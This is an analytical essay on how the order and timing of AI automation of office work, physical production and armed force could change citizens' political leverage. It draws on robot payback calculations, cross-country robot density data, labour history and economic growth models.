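Forecasts differ most on what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, power stations and chip factories to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving, with a median estimate of 50 years.

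Cheap general-purpose robots could arrive long before this. They could build most houses and pick most fruit while chip factories still relied on a few thousand specialists. Losing millions of jobs like these would reduce citizens' leverage much more than losing the last specialist jobs. Lee thinks AI could direct an economy of human workers a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. Cotra's forecast also includes a scenario in which very advanced AI skips ordinary robots and develops tiny self-replicating machines.

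Lee's estimate for manufacturing is closer to the others. Lee expects that getting 100 million to a billion cost-effective robots into use will take 10 to 20 years after somebody builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person. Even if output doubled every year from 54,000 robots, the industry would take about 11 years to make its hundred-millionth, which is close to Lee's lower figure.

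Combining forecasts gives a gap of roughly 8 to 27 years, though none of these forecasters has proposed either of the combinations used here. If AI could do all office work by the start of 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think may happen, and could control robots equally well, Binder's faster build-out would bring hundreds of millions of robots by about 2036, a gap of around eight years. If a capable robot arrived only in 2035, the earliest date Goldberg allows, and Lee's 10 to 20 years followed, the gap would be 17 to 27 years. Slow adoption in offices would shorten the gap in both cases.

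The forecasts below therefore can't be averaged. Several of them start counting only after an event that others consider the hardest part.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date or speed | Main delay or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown; no date for robots |
| Metaculus | A general-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns from video | 74% chance before 2030 | Control and price |
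| Goldberg | Humanoids fit for surgery or work as butlers | Not within ten years of September 2025 | Control |
| Brooks | Humanoids that match people at manual tasks | Not for decades | Control, especially touch |
| Omdia | Humanoids shipped in one year | 1.12 million in 2031 | Design of hands |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids made per year | 5–10 million plausible by the end of 2030 | Manufacturing, after demand surges in late 2027 |
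| Todd | Humanoids made per year | A billion within five years | Manufacturing, if robots are capable and car plants convert |
| Davidson and Hadshar | First doubling of the robot stock | About a year | Starts once AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies |
| Binder | Doubling of electricity output | About four years, then two | Starts once AI can do every remote job |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Pace of AI's effects on society | No date | Adoption |
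| Cotra | AI that could survive and grow without people | More likely than not within ten years | Control |
| Lee | The same | Median of 50 years | Design, repair and manufacturing |

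## Why might countries automate in different orders?

A robot sold at one price worldwide can save money in Germany but not in Bangladesh, where the workers it would replace earn much less. Software also costs about the same in both countries, but it can be cheaper than even low-paid clerks. The gap between automating office work and automating physical production could therefore be short in rich countries and last for decades in poor ones. Governments may also buy armed machines early for reasons that have little to do with wages.

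### How soon does a robot pay for itself?

In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder's robot works as fast as a person and costs nothing to run. A more general rule allows for slower work, electricity and repairs:

payback in hours = robot price ÷ (relative output × hourly wage − hourly running cost)

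Relative output is the robot's output per hour divided by a worker's. Half is realistic for today's humanoids. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that the Chinese company said in January 2026 that its newest robots were at most half as efficient as human workers, and aims to reach 80 per cent by 2027. The table assumes a $30,000 robot that costs $2 an hour to run.

| Hourly wage | Payback at half a worker's output | Payback at 80% of a worker's output |
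|---|---|---|
| $30 | 2,300 hours | 1,400 hours |
| $20 | 3,750 hours | 2,100 hours |
| $6 | 30,000 hours | 10,700 hours |
| $3 | Never | 75,000 hours |

At half a worker's output, the robot saves nothing if the wage is $4 or less, because running it costs at least as much as the labour it replaces. If the robot lasts only 20,000 hours, the wage has to be above $7 for the owner to make any money. Raising output from 50 to 80 per cent of a worker's cuts the payback time by about two fifths at a $30 wage and by nearly two thirds at $6, so better software would make the most difference where robots are barely profitable.

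Few humanoids work around the clock yet. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* describes Digit, a robot that carries baskets of metal parts at a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina. It works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. On that schedule, even Binder's robot would take 125 days to pay for itself. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, says it costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the factory pays $20. If Digit worked half as fast as a person, then even at $10 an hour it would cost as much as the person's wage for the same work.

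The price in the rule should also include the cost of fitting the robot to its job.

### Do high-wage countries use more robots?

If the rule is right, countries with higher wages should have more robots per worker. Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is a rough way to test this. The 2025 figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), as reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

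| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| Sweden | 392 |
| Denmark | 352 |
| United States | 323 |
| Canada | 242 |
| China | 193 |
| Finland | 183 |
| World average | 152 |
| Mexico | 64 |

Mexico and the United States are a good example of the rule that factories use more robots where wages are higher. Both have large car industries, often run by the same companies, but American factories pay several times as much and have five times the robot density.

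Wages explain the rest of the ranking less well. South Korea has more than three times the robot density of the United States without paying higher wages. *Robots and International Economic Development* (2021), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, compared each country's robot use with what its wages would predict, and found the United States 49 per cent below the expected rate. India was 66 per cent below, Brazil 83 per cent and Russia 88 per cent, so cheap labour alone doesn't explain their low robot use. ITIF couldn't say why some countries lead. Carmakers buy more industrial robots than any other industry, but several countries that use fewer robots than their wages predict, including Germany, have many carmakers.

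Purchases in a single year follow wages even less closely. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that robot installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics reports that in India, where wages are far lower, they rose by 15 per cent to almost 10,500, after growing by an average of 27 per cent a year since 2020. One reason may be that companies also buy robots to improve quality, while the payback rule counts only the wages saved. A car plant, for example, can buy a welding robot because it puts every weld in the same place.

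The density figures may not be comparable from year to year. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave South Korea 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees for 2024. A fall to 1,066 in one year is hard to reconcile with the 30,000 robots that Korean factories installed in 2025. A change in how the federation counts workers or robots seems more likely than mass scrapping.

### Ageing and empty posts

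Age explains some of the differences in automation between countries that wages do not. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that ageing alone accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation between countries in robot adoption. They argue that people between 21 and 55 do most of the manual work in factories, so when they become scarce compared with older workers, their wages rise and employers look for machines to do the work.

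Rich countries tend to have older populations and use more robots, so the link between ageing and robot use could be a coincidence. To check, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates decades earlier, which later robot purchases could not have affected. The link remained, and they also found more firms that install robots in the parts of the United States that were ageing faster.

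An ageing population can shorten the time a robot takes to pay for itself, even if wages don't rise. Suppose a factory job pays $6 an hour and produces goods worth $20 an hour after the cost of materials. If the factory can hire somebody, a robot that works at half a person's speed takes 30,000 hours to pay for itself. If nobody applies, the workstation would sit idle without the robot, so the robot adds $10 of output an hour, less $2 to run it, and pays for itself in 3,750 hours.

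South Korea, with one of the world's lowest birth rates and its highest robot density, fits this account. But it also specialises in electronics and cars, the two industries that buy the most robots, so age can't fully explain its robot density.

### Why does China buy so many robots?

China once looked like the clearest exception to the payback rule. The IFR reported that it had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, against 295 in the United States, even though Chinese wages were much lower. As ameliakmichael argued in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, that figure appears to have rested on a count of about 37 million workers that left out private companies. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, which gives a density of 167. The IFR has since revised its method and reported 166 for 2024. ITIF's comparison predates the correction, so it overstated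 how far China's robot use exceeded what its wages would predict.

China is still buying robots faster than one would expect from its wages. Its factories installed 354,000 in 2025, which was 59 per cent of the world total and about 34 for every 10,000 employees counted in the census. American factories installed almost 38,500, or about 30 for every 10,000 of their 12.9 million workers.

Government policy is one likely reason. In Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), Jane Heffner, president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the center of the country's industrial system. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore,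 says China is building up production capability and "accepting waste as the cost". A government with that aim may support robots that a private investor would reject.

A purchase subsidy can't make a robot profitable if it costs more to run than it saves in wages. If the state pays 30 per cent of the price, a half-speed robot replacing $6-an-hour labour pays for itself in 21,000 hours instead of 30,000. But at a $3 wage, even a free robot would lose its owner 50 cents an hour. Competition among suppliers may also have helped China automate. Chinese companies made 55 per cent of the robots that the country installed in 2025, and if they charge less than foreign companies, robots pay for themselves sooner even without a subsidy.

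### Who would buy a sewing robot?

Garment workers are among the world's lowest-paid factory workers. In December 2023, Bangladesh's minimum wage for garment workers became 12,500 taka a month, then worth about $113, or about 54 cents an hour for a 48-hour week. A machine that cost $2 an hour to run would have to sew nearly four times as fast as a person just to cover its running costs.

People still guide most of the world's seams through a sewing machine by hand, though engineers have tried to automate the work. Cloth stretches and folds as a machine moves it, so the American startup Sewbo stiffened the fabric with a plastic that washes out, and in 2016 it used an ordinary robot arm to sew a T-shirt. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, but announced in 2019 that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia.

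These failures only weakly support the payback rule, because sewing is technically difficult as well as badly paid. A robot that handled cloth well might find buyers in rich countries, but even there it would have to compete with Bangladeshi wages, because shops can import shirts. Cleaning, building and repairs have to be done on site. Under the rule, employers in rich countries therefore have more reason to automate that work than to bring back sewing.

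### Office work in Manila and Bangalore

Office software reverses this advantage of low-wage countries. A company doesn't have to ship an AI model to the Philippines or build one for each clerk it replaces. Suppose a model answers a customer's question for five cents and a person answers ten an hour. The model is cheaper at a wage of $20 an hour, when the person's answers cost $2 each, and still cheaper at $1.80 an hour, when they cost 18 cents. The lower wage is roughly what the best-paid of Telexistence's robot operators in Manila earn.

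Outsourced work is especially exposed to automation because a client abroad decides whether to automate it. An Indian ministry may protect its own clerks, but it can't stop an American insurer from using software to process its claims instead of a contractor in Bangalore.

The available figures don't show a collapse in jobs in India's technology industry or the Philippine outsourcing industry. Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, estimated that the industry added about 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, for a total of 5.8 million. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.82 million people at the end of 2024 and expected to reach 1.9 million in 2025. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest technology outsourcing company, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and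 denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason.

Industry totals can hide changes in the work, and growth in 2025 is weak evidence about the effects of later models. Outsourcing may also last longer than a price of five cents per answer suggests, because the most capable AI agents can be expensive with heavy use. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in 2026, enough to pay a large team of Indian programmers. Cheap models threaten routine calls and data entry first, while low wages still offer some protection in work that takes an agent many hours and attempts.

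Filipino workers already step in remotely when robots in Japanese shops fail, and they provide guidance for American driverless taxis. If robots spread in rich countries before they can work alone, the Philippines could lose call-centre jobs but gain some physical work helping these machines.

A poor country could automate much of its office work and still employ people in its fields, workshops and building sites for decades. A rich, ageing country might adopt robots for physical work within a few years of automating its offices.

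### When a state is short of soldiers

Wages are a poor guide to when a government will automate its armed forces. Conscripts often cost very little, so the payback rule would usually favour keeping them. But a country can run short of young people, or its voters may refuse to accept more deaths. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about 20 per cent in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, mainly because there were fewer young men to conscript. A country that lacks soldiers may pay far more for a machine than for a soldier, because the post would otherwise go unguarded. Ukraine's shortage of infantry is also partly why it sends so many robots to the front.

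Armed machines may also appeal to small, rich countries that want more power than their populations allow. Binder argues that a state with few people and an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a much more populous state without one.

Some rulers also fear their own soldiers, and might replace them with machines at a price no factory owner would accept. Suppose a machine costs $40,000 a year and replaces a palace guard who costs $15,000. Replacing 400 guards would cost an extra $10 million a year. If a coup would cost the ruler $10 billion, the machines are worth buying if they reduce the yearly chance of a coup by more than 0.1 percentage points.

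This motive is harder to document than a shortage of recruits, because few rulers would admit to it. Rulers can also hire foreign soldiers, an older alternative to machines, who have fewer relatives in the crowds they may be ordered to suppress. Bahrain has long recruited foreigners, including Pakistanis, into its security forces, and around 2010 the United Arab Emirates hired a battalion that included many Colombians. Machines are also risky, because whoever controls their software could turn all of them against the ruler at once. A ruler who trusts neither the army nor the programmers may prefer to keep rival forces that watch each other.

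### The Gulf states

The predicted order assumes that a country's citizens do its manual work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do nearly all the manual work. Citizens mostly work for the government, so a general strike by citizens would close ministries while construction continued.

Gulf citizens today matter to their rulers more as soldiers, officials, members of powerful families and possible rebels than as workers. Their leverage was never mainly industrial, although Saudi Arabia comes closer to an exception. Saudi workers at the oil company Aramco went on strike in 1953 and 1956, before the king banned strikes. Migrant workers could stop far more work by striking than citizens could, but employers can send them home and recruit others abroad.

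Migrants in these countries earn so little that there is little financial reason to replace them with robots. A labourer who earns $300 a month for 48-hour weeks is paid about $1.45 an hour, while a half-speed robot saves money only if it replaces labour that costs more than $4 an hour. Housing, food and recruitment add to the cost of a migrant, but probably not enough to make the robot cheaper. A government might still subsidise robots to reduce its reliance on foreigners, and could do so without weakening its own citizens much.

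Office automation would affect citizens more directly. But Gulf governments created many of their office jobs to share out oil money, and needed only part of the work. Software that can process permits doesn't remove the political reason for employing the officials who used to process them. These countries could automate much of their administration and keep paying almost everyone who used to do the work.

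### Could authoritarian states build automated industry faster?

An authoritarian government might have an advantage once AI can run factories and build more of them, because it can hold down consumption to pay for investment and overrule people who object to a mine or a power line near their homes. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast.

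Under Binder's growth rates, a country that automates later could overtake one that automated first. An automated economy doubles roughly every year if it reinvests everything, but every 20 months if it reinvests only half. Suppose a democracy begins two years before an authoritarian rival but reinvests half, while the rival reinvests everything. If both start at the same size, the rival catches up three years after it begins, when each economy is eight times its original size, and then pulls ahead. The democracy could avoid this by reinvesting more, and Binder expects competition to push countries to do so.

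One reply is that authoritarian governments are bad at innovation. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) sets out the traditional case for this view. Autocrats frighten investors by seizing funds and interfering with money and exchange rates, and they suppress the free exchange of information that helps invention. Tight control therefore holds back growth, but loosening it may bring down the regime, a choice the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the "king's dilemma". The same article argues that China's leaders escaped the dilemma by adapting, so the traditional case is no longer conclusive.

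In an article for the IMF (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that coordinated economies grow quickly while copying known methods, then stall when they have to invent new ones. Western Europe adopted American mass production after the Second World War and had used up the backlog of American technology by the 1970s. Japan also lost technological momentum. These were mostly democracies, so the examples are better evidence about central coordination than about authoritarian rule.

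Frey's argument may also apply too late to decide the race. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on new technology, and coordinated economies have been good at copying on a huge scale. The ability to invent would matter more after a few doublings, when Binder expects AI to transform production methods, but by then one country might already be far ahead. If AI did most of the inventing, a lack of free debate among people might be less of a handicap.

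Factories built on a dictator's orders may not be useful. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials exaggerated their results to please their superiors, and villagers melted down tools to make steel that was often worthless. AI could give a ruler more accurate reports if officials didn't control what went into them. A regime might also slow automation that threatened millions of jobs, for fear of unrest.

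Today's robot figures show no general authoritarian advantage. Democracies such as South Korea, Germany and Japan have far higher robot densities than China, though China is now installing robots at a slightly faster rate per worker than the United States. The speed of building also depends on more than the kind of regime. Binder's example of a place that loses out is an American state that bans the robots, so the factories are built in a neighbouring state instead.

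## What would each order of automation do to citizens' leverage?

AI could automate office work, physical production and armed force in any of six orders. For simplicity, the table below assumes that each is fully automated before automation of the next begins, and it leaves out the engineers who run the machines.

| Order | Whom the ruler still needs after the first step | And after the second | What these people could stop |
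|---|---|---|---|
| Office, production, force | Manual workers, soldiers and police | Soldiers and police | At first supplies and repression, later only repression |
| Office, force, production | Manual workers, soldiers and police | Manual workers | At first supplies and repression, later only supplies |
| Force, office, production | Officials and manual workers | Manual workers | At first paperwork and supplies, later only supplies |
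| Force, production, office | Officials and manual workers | Officials | At first paperwork and supplies, later only paperwork |
| Production, office, force | Officials, soldiers and police | Soldiers and police | At first paperwork and repression, later only repression |
| Production, force, office | Officials, soldiers and police | Officials | At first paperwork and repression, later only paperwork |

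The last people a ruler needs will be manual workers, officials, or soldiers and police, depending on which work AI automates last. The smaller that group is, the less it costs to buy its loyalty. The United States has about two million soldiers and police officers. A ruler with $20 billion a year to spend on loyalty could give each of them $10,000, but 50 million manual workers would get only $400 each.

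### Would manual workers gain from office automation?

If AI automates office work first, the supply of manual workers becomes the main limit on growth. Binder expects that once AI can do people's cognitive work, investors would rush to build robots and automated factories and outbid everyone else for construction workers. More people might crowd into factories while the boom lasted.

The economist Pascual Restrepo's growth model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) also predicts a temporary gain. Workers can earn a large premium while machines can't yet do their tasks, but the premium disappears once machines can do the last of those tasks. Pay drops suddenly if the obstacle to automation was a missing algorithm, but adjusts gradually if it was a shortage of computing power.

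Neither Binder nor Restrepo claims that manual workers would gain political power. Scarcity would raise their leverage as well as their pay, but laid-off office workers would compete for the same jobs, and AI could help employers plan around strikes. The power-line crews from the earlier example show how these effects might combine, again with invented figures.

| Stage | Loss per week of refusal | Weeks to replace | Leverage |
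|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $60 million | 30 | $1,800 million |
| The boom begins | $120 million | 30 | $3,600 million |
| Former office workers have trained as line workers | $120 million | 10 | $1,200 million |
| AI also reroutes power and reschedules production | $40 million | 10 | $400 million |

The crews' leverage doubles and then falls well below where it started. In a trade with a three- or four-year apprenticeship, the period of higher leverage could last about that long. Labourers whose jobs take a week to learn might hardly notice it.

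### Coal miners and oil workers

Some workers can stop far more than their own output. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) argues that this power partly explains the rise of mass democracy. Most coal came from a few regions and moved through a few railways, canals and docks. Coal miners worked underground in pairs, with little supervision, and could cut off the energy that factories and cities relied on.

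They used this power often. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. In 1889 a wave of strikes in the German mines pushed Kaiser Wilhelm II to support labour reforms. Mitchell argues that the danger of such strikes helped persuade industrial owners and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and a welfare state.

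Oil gave workers fewer opportunities to disrupt the energy supply than coal did. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so producing it takes fewer workers per unit of energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumps replaced railway crews. Tankers often left port without a final destination, and could load elsewhere if workers at one oilfield went on strike. After the Second World War, American planners helped Europe switch from coal to oil, partly to weaken its miners.

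Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk, and the oil network to a grid with many paths. If a country imports all its fuel through one port, a strike there stops all its fuel imports. If it has five ports that each handle a fifth of the fuel but could each handle a quarter, closing one doesn't reduce the total, and closing two reduces it by only a quarter.

Mitchell later expanded the article into a book, which critics say puts too much weight on the fuel. Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, objects that the book leaves out the parties, newspapers and shared ideas that turned scattered strikes into a political movement. Labban also calls it selective about oil. It omits the Mexican oil strikes of the 1930s, which ended with the government nationalising the industry, although Mitchell's article lists one of them as decisive.

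Iran is harder to explain with Mitchell's argument. According to *Reasons to Revolt* (Jafari 2014), strikes by tens of thousands of oil workers in 1978 and 1979 paralysed the state and prepared the way for the Shah's fall. Oil workers could evidently be as powerful as miners when a mass movement supported them. Workers at a junction can do damage, but they also need organisation and allies to win anything.

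### Who could interrupt supply today?

A modern economy has several such junctions, which differ mainly in how soon a stoppage hurts and how easily an employer can get around it.

| Site | How soon a stoppage hurts | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | At once if operators shut it down; after storms or breakdowns if repair crews refuse to work | Emergency crews, private generators, power from neighbouring regions |
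| Ports | Within days or weeks | Stockpiles, other ports, air freight |
| Advanced chip plants | Within months | Stocks of chips, and machines already in use |
| Data centres | Slowly, as equipment fails | Moving the computing to another site |

Dockworkers have shown the most leverage recently. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports on the American East and Gulf coasts. They returned to work after three days with a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and their next contract kept limits on automation. One union represented them on both coasts, so shipping companies couldn't just switch to a nearby port.

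Chip plant workers would have limited leverage, even though one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. Equipment does nearly all the handling in the plants, and existing chips keep working when production of new ones stops. When thousands of Samsung workers went on strike in July 2024, the company said its output hadn't suffered. A long stoppage by specialist engineers would be more serious, though it would slow an automated state's growth more than it would disrupt its daily operation.

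A finished data centre needs few people, and its owner can often send the work elsewhere, much as oil companies redirected tankers. But it needs electricity, and the workers who build new data centres are in demand. If offices ran on AI, a power cut would stop ministries as well as trains, so grid workers would gain leverage over the government.

A government determined to win can still absorb large losses. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers who had gone on strike illegally. Rebuilding the workforce took years because controllers take years to train. In the meantime, supervisors, staff who hadn't joined the strike and military controllers kept a reduced service running. The government's victory depended partly on soldiers' willingness to do the strikers' work.

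### If production or force comes second

If AI automates office work first and physical production second, as in the original prediction, soldiers and police will be the only people left who can refuse to cooperate. They might protect everybody else, like the troops who declined to shoot in earlier crises, especially if they have relatives in the crowd. But the ruler can pay them well out of the income from automated factories and recruit from a single loyal region.

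The soldiers may also become the real rulers. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors, murdered one and sold the throne to the highest bidder. If soldiers took power, ordinary citizens would have no work to withhold and would depend on the soldiers' goodwill.

If force comes second instead, manual workers can still strike, but they lose the clerks who could have warned them that the government was preparing to arrest their leaders and the soldiers who could have refused to confront them. Because manual workers make and repair the weapons, they gain the leverage over the ruler that soldiers had when they could refuse orders. But the ruler can stockpile weapons before a strike. A government that had 500,000 drones in storage and used 10,000 a week could continue a crackdown for 50 weeks after the last drone factory closed, which is longer than most strikers could go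 without pay.

The difference between this order and the predicted one depends on what kind of force the machines can use. As long as they can only destroy, the ruler still needs police officers to arrest and guard strikers, and those officers can refuse.

### When the threat of revolt fades

Drones have already made force-first orders more plausible, at least for destruction. The danger is easiest to see through a theory of why elites ever gave up power. Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson set it out in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). It works as follows:

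1. Poor citizens outnumber the elite, but they can threaten a revolt only occasionally, such as during a recession or after a lost war.
2. The elite can offer them money during the crisis. Everyone knows it could take the money back once the danger has passed.
3. Giving them the vote is a more believable promise, because it changes who will set taxes in the future.
4. The elite extends the vote if this costs it less than repression or revolution.

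Britain's Reform Act of 1832, for instance, gave more men the vote after riots in Bristol and other cities. The theory also implies that if the threat of revolt is constant, the elite can offer welfare without democracy, because it has to keep its promises anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became fully democratic.

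Fear of revolt can't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand's women won it in 1893 without any prospect of an armed uprising, and parties have often enfranchised people whose support they hoped to gain. But where fear did matter, armed machines would weaken it. A ruler who cares only about cost will concede when:

cost of concessions < cost of repression + output lost through repression

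The figures below are invented, and the cost of using soldiers includes the risk that they mutiny.

| Situation | Concessions | Repression | Output lost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | $10 billion | $15 billion | $6 billion | Concede |
| Armed drones | $10 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | Repress |
| Armed drones, and workers who are harder to replace | $10 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion | Concede |

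Workers could therefore still win concessions without any threat of revolt, but only if their strikes did enough damage by themselves. Groups whose strikes did little damage would lose the most leverage, because they had relied on the fear of a wider uprising.

Strikes gave Iraq's oil workers little leverage against superior force. In June 1946, Mitchell recounts, a strike for a union and a pension ended with ten workers dead and 27 injured. In 1948 strikers shut down the K3 pumping station, a good target because the country's main pipeline divided there and it supplied fuel to other stations. After two weeks the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the food supply. The strikers set off to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah, imprisoned the leaders and sent the rest back to work.

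Armed drones could have replaced the machine guns at K3 but could not have made the arrests at Fallujah, so a ruler whose machines can only kill might find it harder to get the oil flowing again.

Coal miners under military occupation did no better, despite their place in the energy system. *Maggie Clinton reviews Victor Seow, Carbon Technocracy* describes the Fushun mine in north-eastern China, which a Japanese company developed after 1907. The fall of the Qing empire had uprooted many Chinese workers and left them vulnerable. Managers fingerprinted and policed them, and tried to replace as many as possible with machines. They also raised wages and shortened hours to make the miners more productive, and this held back the kind of worker power that Mitchell describes.

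After resistance near the Fushun mine in 1932, Japanese soldiers killed about 3,000 Chinese civilians. By the Second World War, the mines relied on forced labour. Japan badly needed Fushun's coal, but managers treated workers better only when they found it useful. Fushun combined plentiful replacements, close surveillance and soldiers with little sympathy for the workers. These are the conditions that would most weaken manual workers if AI automated armed force first.

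The theory of concessions also implies that citizens who expect armed machines to remove the threat of revolt have good reason to demand lasting rights while that threat still exists. A ruler who expects the same has good reason to stall. Drago and Laine warn that rulers who have averted a revolt with concessions could always return to repression.

### If production comes first

Physical production is unlikely to be fully automated first, because designing, programming and planning a factory are office work. But a country could come close to that order if it let companies automate their plants while protecting civil servants' jobs by law. It would still need officials, soldiers and police, but most other people would lose the leverage that striking gives them.

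Oil states are a partial parallel, because oil brings in money with few workers but still requires people to guard the wells and keep the accounts. Eibl and Hertog, in a study quoted by Drago and Laine, write that a small entourage around Equatorial Guinea's president monopolised the oil wealth. The president built up the security services, which kept him in power, while the rest of the state remained rudimentary.

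Officials might do more for other citizens than soldiers would, because officials handle everyone's records and can expose abuses. But if state jobs became almost the only secure work, officials might resist sharing the proceeds of automated production, and a ruler could threaten to fire any critic's relatives.

Farming is a milder example. In 1900 about two fifths of American workers worked on farms, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Farm labourers lost leverage as machines replaced them, but their children became factory workers and clerks, whom employers and governments also needed. Automating physical production first would be more dangerous than the mechanisation of farming if offices and armies weren't hiring displaced workers.

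### If all three come close together

If AI automated everything within a few years, no group would have exceptional leverage for long. People would also have little time to notice and correct a dangerous concentration of power.

Automating all three at once does have one advantage for citizens. If clerks, line crews and soldiers all expect to become replaceable in the same year, they have a common reason to demand safeguards beforehand, while they can still stop paperwork, supplies and repression together. When machines replace one group at a time, a ruler can buy the cooperation of those who remain. The line crews may accept a pay rise and ignore the dismissed clerks, and the soldiers may later ignore the line crews.

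Clerks, electricians and soldiers would need to see automation coming to form a coalition in time. They might well form one too late, since AI progress in November 2026 surprised even the professional forecasters at the AI Futures Project.

### Work that nobody would miss

In the long run, the six orders lead to the same outcome. Restrepo models an economy where AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power and energy, and where the supply of computing power keeps growing. The model divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, which may include energy production, logistics and national security, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and judging court cases, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

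The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. Some supplementary work may stay in human hands, but only because it isn't worth the computing power to replace the people who do it. Pay therefore has a ceiling:

highest wage = computing needed to do the work × value of a unit of computing

Suppose it costs $30,000 in computing and energy to do a year of a carpenter's work. The carpenter then can't earn more than that for long, even if the economy grows a thousandfold.

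The share of income that goes to labour also has a ceiling:

labour's share ≤ human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing)

Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all of today's computers together perform about 10²¹. At the top of that range, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁷. Total computing power would match this after about 23 doublings, and labour's share of income could then be no more than half. After another hundredfold increase in computing power, it could be no more than 1 per cent.

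Workers as a group wouldn't necessarily become poorer. Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. The argument fails if such a zone has to compete with the AI economy for land, energy or other scarce resources. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems that use land and energy more productively could price people out of necessities.

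In Restrepo's model, workers can earn good pay and still lose their leverage. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse. In the model's long run, the loss would be barely noticeable, and "we would not be missed." A carpenter might still have a good income and plenty of customers, but carpenters would gain no leverage by going on strike.

### Can rights protect people whom nobody needs?

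Many people already live well without any leverage from work. Retired people don't work in factories or serve in the army, yet rich countries spend more on pensions than on almost anything else. They can vote, own property and go to court, and most of their fellow citizens think it would be wrong to abandon them. On this view, leverage explains how people won their rights but not why they still have them.

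Evidence from oil supports part of this objection. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway is also an example of how property can spread the gains, with a public oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

But no oil state has stopped needing people altogether. Norway still depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so its success doesn't show that rights would survive without that dependence. Pensioners' rights don't show this either, because pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to retire themselves.

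Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Companies that profited from AI could use the money to influence the law and public opinion, so voters might not want the protections they were losing.

Competition between countries could add to the pressure. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues, which argues that states have to adopt social structures that keep them competitive with their rivals. A democracy that spent heavily on its citizens might fall behind a rival that put everything into weapons and factories. Drago and Laine still accept that cultures and institutions are powerful and slow to change, and they think democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the worst outcome.

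The objection is strongest for established democracies over a few decades, and weakest for countries where courts already defer to the ruler. Its strength also depends on the order of automation. A court can order a prisoner's release, but a prison officer has to open the door. If machines replace officials and police late, there will still be people who can carry out such rulings against a ruler's wishes. If machines replace them early, the same rights will depend on who controls the software, and rulings could go unenforced even if judges remained human, as Restrepo's examples suggest they might.

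### When the length of the gap matters more

The order matters most when each stage lasts long enough for people to use their leverage. If manual workers become indispensable for only two years, they may win a large bonus but won't have time to found a party, win an election and change the constitution. They would end up in much the same position as if all three kinds of work had been automated at once.

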